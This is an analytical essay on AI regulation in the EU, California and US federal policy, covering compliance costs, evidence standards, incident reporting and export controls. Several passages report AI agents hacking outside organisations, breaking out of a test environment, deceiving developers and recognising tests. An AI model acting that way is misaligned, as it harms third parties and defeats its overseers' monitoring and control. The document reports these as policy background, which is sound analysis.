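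The Commission also estimated the cost of compliance when it proposed the Act in 2021. For a high-risk system priced at €170,000, it expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on complying and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having its compliance checked, together roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the price. The estimate did not cover general-purpose models, because the first draft had no chapter on them.

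### The tiers and the evidence behind them

The Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The table shows the tiers after the 2026 amendments.

| Tier | Examples | Level of evidence behind it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, mass scraping of face photos | Mixed, from conjecture to realised harm | 2 February 2025 |
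| Prohibited, added in 2026 | Making sexual images of people without consent | Realised harm | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit, welfare benefits, policing | Realised harm for some, conjecture for others | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI safety parts in medical devices or lifts | Mostly conjecture about AI, long experience of the products | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Realised harm for deepfakes, little for chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
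| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | None, so no duties | – |
| General-purpose models | Models behind ChatGPT or Gemini | Conjecture for the gravest risks | 2 August 2025 |

Legislators had good evidence for some of the bans. By the end of 2022, authorities in Italy, Greece and France had each fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million for building a face-recognition database from photos it had collected online. The ban on AI that manipulates people subliminally rested mostly on conjecture, but it applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

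The high-risk tier is just as mixed. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud after using a risk-scoring system to choose whom to check. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. Legislators had no comparable case for AI that helps run water or electricity supplies, yet they put it in the same tier.

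Companies selling high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the systems. Before selling a system, they must show that they have done so. This requirement is the part of the Act closest to the strong form of precaution, but it still falls short because companies check their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

The Act leaves AI in its lowest risk tier under existing law, which is regulatory restraint. This tier probably covers far more products than the others do. In 2021 the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk.

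### ChatGPT arrives halfway through

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI by its intended purpose. This works for software that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Under that draft, the main duty for an ordinary chatbot would have been to tell people they were talking to a machine. National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but left the details for later. Legislators settled most of the final rules for general-purpose models in 2023. France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for self-regulation that November.

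People who favour waiting can fairly cite this as a case of lawmakers failing to foresee ChatGPT, the most important product in the field, 19 months before it appeared. But the slow process helped, because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT arrived. If legislators had finished in 2022, they would have had to amend it almost at once.

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 operations (individual additions and multiplications) to train it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm from its high capabilities.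 Its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Computing power is only a rough stand-in for capability. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, the cheap model that would have escaped California's SB 1047, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By that rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Unlike a fixed cost limit, the EU threshold can be changed by the Commission without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

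The evidence for the systemic-risk duties was thin when the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. RAND and OpenAI had published their biological trials two months earlier, and neither found a statistically significant effect. The voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, explicitly invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

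Legislators therefore acted on conjecture. They guessed right about hacking, at least, since models were breaking into well-built practice networks less than three years later. If they had been wrong, the mistake would have done fairly little damage, because these are mostly process rules and the strictest apply to a few large companies.

### The Digital Omnibus

The technical standards supporting the high-risk duties were late. The Act requires companies to use suitable data and ensure adequate accuracy, but leaves European standards bodies to specify what that means. A company that follows the published standards is presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. European Parliament Research notes that the standards bodies missed both dates. They published the first standard, on quality management,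 in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but could not settle how the Act should apply to products already under EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in May, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

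| | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (originally August 2026) | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (originally August 2027) | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Training staff to understand AI | Governments encourage it, companies have no duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a result |
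| Machine-readable marks on output from AI systems already on sale | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual deepfakes | No change | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explained the delay by saying that standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and keeping the original date risked a large rise in costs. In Pindyck's terms these would have been sunk costs, because a company that built its own compliance system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standards appeared. That is a good argument for a delay, but it concerns readiness, and nobody had to show that hiring software or benefit scoring was safer than legislators had thought in 2024.

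Critics attacked the Omnibus from both sides. Civil-society groups saw it as a retreat from fundamental rights, since people would wait another 16 months for protection against biased or faulty systems. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she complained that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had only given itself more time. She has a point, since the main requirements will be much the same when they apply.

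Some people will wait even longer, because the high-risk duties do not cover a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030, but a private employer could go on for years using hiring software first sold in November 2027. This exemption also gives companies a reason to launch products just before the deadline. EU laws on discrimination and personal data still protect people in the meantime.

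The Omnibus weakens the claim that governments never relax early rules. The EU loosened several of its own within two years, although California and New York only made their chatbot rules stricter. But the Omnibus took more than seven months to pass even though it mainly changed dates, which is slow for a technology whose hacking ability was doubling every few months.

The delay also means, oddly, that the duties covering hiring and welfare, where people had already suffered harm, do not apply yet, while the duties on systemic risk, which began as conjecture, do. This is mostly because the hiring and welfare duties need more detailed standards. A developer can describe its own tests without a common standard, but a small company that must prove its software is accurate needs to know how accurate is enough.

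### What the Commission has enforced

By 5 December 2026, everything in the Act's tiers applied except the high-risk duties. Since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents, give it access to the models for testing, and reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

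The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

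In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a developer or restricted a model under the Act.

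It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Legislators exempted research and testing before a product reaches the market, presumably because they expected the danger to start once customers used it. Constantin cites lawyers who think this exemption covers the hacking tests. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, which suggests the Act does apply to them. If the lawyers are right, the EU wrote its rules before harm occurred but left out the stage at which the first serious incidents took place. The duty to report serious incidents is also limited to events that have led to actual harm.

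The AI Office also has few people for this work. It employed more than 140 staff in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Just over 40 were in its safety unit, little more than one for each company that received a request. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves and urged the EU to build up its ability to check those declarations.

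In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexual deepfakes under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The AI Act's own deepfake ban began to apply almost 11 months after X had restricted Grok's image tool. It covers systems meant to make such images and those that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A developer therefore has to think about misuse before release, which the American 48-hour removal rule does not require.

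### What earlier digital rules cost

Most of the AI Act is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on innovation. People who think European precaution is expensive usually cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that the Italian authority used against Replika. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so economists have had time to study it.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that after GDPR took effect, about a third of available apps disappeared and launches of new apps fell by half. The fall in launches probably matters more than the disappearances, because most apps have hardly any users. Nobody can tell beforehand which apps will become popular, so halving launches loses some that would have succeeded. Using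 a model of the app market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that GDPR would cut the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

This study is a serious attempt to count the useful products Thierer worries about, which nobody misses because they never existed. Its main weakness is that GDPR affected the whole app store at once, so there was no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. If something else drove developers away in 2018, such as a change in Google's own policies, its effect could be mistaken for GDPR's.

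*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. It found that the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent. Together, those figures would mean that GDPR halved EU venture funding within months, which is hard to believe of a law that investors had known about for two years. American venture investment was booming in 2018, and this method counts that boom as an EU loss. Some of the decline may well be real, but its size is doubtful.

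There is also evidence that early rules suit established companies, a claim for which prof serious gave no example. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent after GDPR took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google gaining market share relative to smaller rivals. By the end of the year, websites were using as many suppliers as before.

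These results carry over best to the high-risk tier. A small company selling hiring software faces costs that hardly depend on how many customers it has, much as app developers did under GDPR. Uncertainty about the missing standards could also deter investors, and the postponement prolongs that uncertainty. But GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, while the AI Act leaves most AI products alone. The comparison is weak for the largest general-purpose models, because a company that can pay to train a model with 10^25 operations can afford to write a safety report.

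The studies of apps and investment also leave out GDPR's benefits. If an app survived by selling data its users would have refused to share, its disappearance was part of the purpose of the law. Some people did want the choice to refuse. Aridor, Che and Salz found that the number of consumers an online travel company's software could observe fell by about 12.5 per cent under GDPR, apparently because people opted out of tracking. GDPR also allowed Italy to act early against Replika, and neither study measures the value of that.

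## California: a veto for lack of evidence, then a disclosure law

While the EU was finishing its AI Act, California's legislators were working on a bill about similar catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked for a better empirical basis. Exactly a year later, he signed a milder law that mostly requires companies to disclose what they know.

### What SB 1047 would have required

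State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), or SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It focused on "critical harm", which mainly meant either mass casualties from weapons such as biological weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little supervision. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which made it a rough test of marginal risk.

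Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

Most of these are process rules, but SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without applying for a licence, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they judged badly. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up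 to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Supporters thought the bill was modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it created no licensing regime.

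### "Little scientific evidence"

Roll Call (2024) reported that the bill's opponents included Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress. In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), an industry coalition complained that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised the objection about evidence in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they were liable for what others did with them. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its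 plan for a public computing cluster.

Lofgren was largely right about the evidence at the time. Nobody had died in an AI-assisted attack of this kind, and the biological trials RAND and OpenAI published that January found no statistically significant effect. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, cited warnings from developers and from biologists such as Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. These warnings were informed opinion about the near future, closer to conjecture than to measured capability.

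Wiener was more convincing on standards, writing that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear. The EU's experience partly supports him, since late standards delayed its rules on hiring and welfare software but not its duties on the largest models. SB 1047 resembled those duties in relying mainly on developers' own protocols.

In a later letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats also published, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. This is a good idea because they would work against someone using an open-weight model or no AI at all. But they would do nothing about hacking, which requires only a computer.

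The opponents' distinction between hypothetical and demonstrable risks now looks weaker. The eight Democrats wrote to Newsom that the bill neglected "demonstrable AI risks like misinformation", according to Roll Call. Researchers then found no measurable effect of AI misinformation on that year's elections. Within two years, AI systems had a measured ability to hack, one of the risks SB 1047 addressed.

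### What Newsom asked for

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He therefore rejected Schwarz's view that governments should wait for actual harm. But he would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

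Newsom did not define that phrase. He probably meant measuring what successive models can do and projecting the trend, as AISI later did when it estimated how quickly models' hacking ability was doubling. If so, he wanted measurements of capability before regulating, but did not require an incident or a victim.

Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough. He named no capability that would justify a rule like SB 1047's, so nobody could tell when his condition had been met. The bill would also have produced some of the evidence he wanted, because it would have required developers to test their models and keep the results.

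His other main objection was that a threshold based on size would miss small, specialised models and give the public "a false sense of security". DeepSeek's V3 was soon a good example of a model the threshold would miss, since training it took only about a thirtieth of the computing power set in the bill.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. That test suits hiring software but works poorly for weapons, because someone could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen. The danger would then depend on what the model could do, regardless of what its developer had sold it for.

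Newsom was less demanding about evidence for other AI bills. He said he had signed more than a dozen in the previous 30 days to deal with "specific, known risks". These presumably included the two election-deepfake laws, which addressed a harm that hardly appeared that year.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He also mocked Newsom for treating the risks as urgent while insisting on caution. Newsom could consistently hold both views, since a danger can be urgent even if a particular bill is badly designed. But he put no other binding rule in the bill's place, so testing for catastrophic risks remained voluntary.

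Newsom did ask a group of experts for advice. Fortune (2024) reported that the group would be led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Li was also one of 17 authors of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article whose first author was Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. It argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. This resembles Pindyck's point about sunk costs, because it requires better evidence for rules that are harder to undo. The article's four milestones included research on AI's marginal risk and a plan matching policies to different conditions. It also called for incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about it.

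Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, wanting to keep the existing rules for computer systems until people understood the marginal risks of AI.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtle bias in the associations it makes is much harder to detect. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some harms that nobody has properly looked for.

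Companies even have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help someone sue the company. A careful lawyer may therefore prefer to have no record unless the law requires one.

They also accuse industries of using calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as happened with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the subject. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the letter that Lofgren and other representatives sent to Newsom.

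The striking similarity proves little. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was dismissing strong evidence of realised harm, while Lofgren was right that such evidence was missing. Asking for more evidence is sometimes the right response, and anyone who had done so before the US government's swine flu vaccinations in 1976 would now look wise.

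Bias is a more serious problem, although it does not always make AI look safer. Developers publicise the dangers of their own models, and critics suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the dangers of GPT-2. People who think companies overstate the danger therefore have as much reason to want independent tests as people who think companies hide it.

The best part of the reply is about process rules, which produce information. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15, including requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

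This reverses the usual argument for waiting, since people who want more evidence should want rules that supply it. It also narrows the dispute considerably, because the 2024 article called for strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and a duty to publish a safety plan commits a government to very little.

Casper and colleagues make process rules sound a little too easy. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which seems fair, but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which cost more and could delay a release. They answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do such things. That is reassuring about those three companies, but not about smaller competitors.

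### The charge about industry ties

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect, including Li's World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

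The criticism is justified because the article was explicitly about policy, and readers deserved to know who might gain from it. But the ties do not refute the argument, and 12 of the authors faced no such charge. Casper and colleagues' phrase "conveniently hidden" is also too strong for Li, whose company was in the news.

Five of the 17 authors, including Bommasani and Li, later worked on the report that Newsom had requested, which favoured mandatory transparency. That counts against the suspicion that the authors wanted only to delay regulation, though not conclusively, because disclosure rules are fairly cheap and a young company might be exempt from most of them.

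In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) later acknowledged that AI research is entangled with an industry that has an interest in policy. He still wanted policymakers to rely on rigorous evidence and scientific consensus, and he proposed that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, help form that consensus, drawing on the example of the UN's climate panel. NeurIPS could probably manage conflicts of interest, as he suggests. Speed is a bigger problem, since the climate panel has produced six full assessments in 37 years.

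### The expert report of June 2025

Newsom's experts reported on 17 June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they counted historical comparisons, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harm already observed. In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

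The nuclear example shows that prediction can be good evidence, but it makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are. Physicists could predict the explosion because they had a well-tested theory. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and note that the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Forecasts about AI therefore deserve much less confidence, but that isn't a reason to ignore them.

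Historical comparison is easier to misuse, because the choice of cases can determine the conclusion. The report's main cases were the early internet, where designers' first decisions proved hard to change, and the tobacco and oil industries, which misrepresented what they knew. All three favour early action or more disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. The comparison would have been more balanced if one of the main cases had been a false alarm.

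They also described what had changed since the veto. Models had become much better at multi-step reasoning, and AI agents could carry out tasks such as ordering groceries with little help. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and in April 2025 the company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. There was also more evidence of models deceiving their developers and recognising when they were being tested.

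This was a rough version of the trajectory analysis that Newsom had wanted, only nine months after he asked for it. Some of the risks were now based on measured capabilities rather than conjecture. But that summer's laboratory trial with novices suggested that the biological results were weaker than they sound. Much of the evidence also came from what companies had chosen to publish about their own models, so Newsom needed them to keep supplying it if he wanted policy to follow such evidence.

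### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, also by Wiener, requires them to do so. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the bill he vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
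| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and pay for a yearly audit | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Not allowed if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed once the company publishes a report on the model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
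| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's rules may not cover internal use. California's law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

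SB 53 keeps the size threshold that Newsom had criticised, so DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen outside this law too. Casper and colleagues had defended such thresholds for process rules because the worst result is usually some unnecessary paperwork. That defence is reasonable, since a crude threshold does far more damage in a law that can keep a product off the market. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

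The law makes if-then commitments partly enforceable. A company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its plan. The company can still weaken the plan, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. The threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a weaker plan is easier to follow.

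SB 53's penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignored SB 53 would probably lose more from bad publicity than from the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is the closest parallel to California's law. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Both laws are vulnerable to federal attempts to override state AI rules.

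Companies' safety plans and reports on new models are public, so anyone can compare them. It is much harder to judge how well incident reporting has worked since January 2026. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

### Reports that wait for harm

One weakness in the reporting rules is already clear from the text of the law. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a company must report require harm to have occurred. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that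 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied the rules as they stood in April 2026 and found, in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, that only the deception trigger works without confirmed harm. They quote the definition from the law's whistleblower chapter, which also counts property damage when someone steals a model's weights. The definition for company reports is even narrower. If thieves used a stolen model to take $900 million without injuring anyone, its developer would probably not have to report the theft.

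A developer may notice that somebody has copied its model but be unable to see what the thieves do with it. The victims of any resulting harm may not know that AI was involved, so nobody may be able to connect the harm with the theft. The legislature wrote that timely reports would tell the authorities about "emerging risks", but most of the events that trigger a report happen too late for that.

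The July 2026 incidents show how much the definition matters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during tests, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could have applied. It might cover the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment, depending on how they did it, but Anthropic described its models as reckless, which is different from deceiving their developer.

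SB 1047 would have required reports of a broader range of incidents. Developers would have had to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own without a user's request or important safety controls failed. That would probably have covered at least some of the July cases. In this respect, California's second attempt ties reporting more closely to actual harm than its first did, although the experts had just advised the state to look beyond observed harm.

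Gomez and colleagues also tested their own eight criteria on ten real incidents. They judged that five warranted international action and two a lower-level alert, and they dismissed three. Ten incidents are too few to show how often such criteria would give the wrong result, and other assessors might have classified some incidents differently. But anyone can check the criticism of SB 53 against the law, so it does not depend on this test.

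Their second criticism is that SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so it misses harm that builds up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, though no single image was a catastrophe. This fault is less serious, because a law about catastrophes does not have to cover everything, and California has other laws for deepfakes and companion chatbots, including SB 243.

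Requiring reports before harm occurs also creates problems. Companies and officials could argue at length about whether an event "demonstrably" raised a risk, and a small office could receive more reports than it can read. Gomez and colleagues suggest a short list of events that companies must always report, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. The theft of a frontier model's weights belongs on such a list because it is easy to define and because a developer cannot recall a stolen model, just as it cannot recall one it has published.

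## United States federal policy: from restraint to holding back models

While California was working towards SB 53, the federal government was removing its own AI rules. President Donald Trump made regulatory restraint official policy in January 2025, but in June 2026 his administration used export controls to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market.

### Restraint as declared policy

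President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had mostly imposed procedural requirements on AI companies, and the reporting duty proposed under it was the very light one that Winter and Bullock describe.

Trump's officials argued that regulation would slow American companies in their race with China, that differing state laws would be hard to follow, and that fears of catastrophe were speculative. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Most of the more than 90 measures in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 were meant to speed up the building and use of AI. But the plan also had the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards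 and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for national security risks.

Congress tried to impose restraint on the states as well. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn to pass it as part of a defence bill, but failed.

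The moratorium went further than regulatory restraint, because even a state that found evidence of realistic harm in the second year would have had to wait for Congress or rely on its general laws. It could have blocked the first rules for companion chatbots, which California and New York wrote within months of the Senate vote.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an executive order cannot override a state law. It can only tell federal officials what to do. This one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also asked for a federal law to replace state AI laws, with an exception for child safety.

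State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight. Counting all the bills makes the patchwork of state laws look much worse than it was, because companies don't have to comply with bills that fail. Even 150 laws could be a serious burden for a small company that sells in every state. That is an argument for a single federal rule, which the administration was not yet offering.

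### The order of June 2026

The administration began to reconsider after April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the hacking ability it showed in tests. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, and the administration drafted an order for voluntary reviews instead.

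Even the voluntary order nearly failed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours before it, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump's supporters were divided, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had just asked him for mandatory testing.

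Trump signed a lighter version on 2 June, which cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".
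3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model.

The order covers only hacking, so the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under it. The order also disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

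### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

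Lutnick was using an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

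On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and the models returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique that had worried the government, and had promised government testers more access and faster warnings about weaknesses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

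### What evidence the government had

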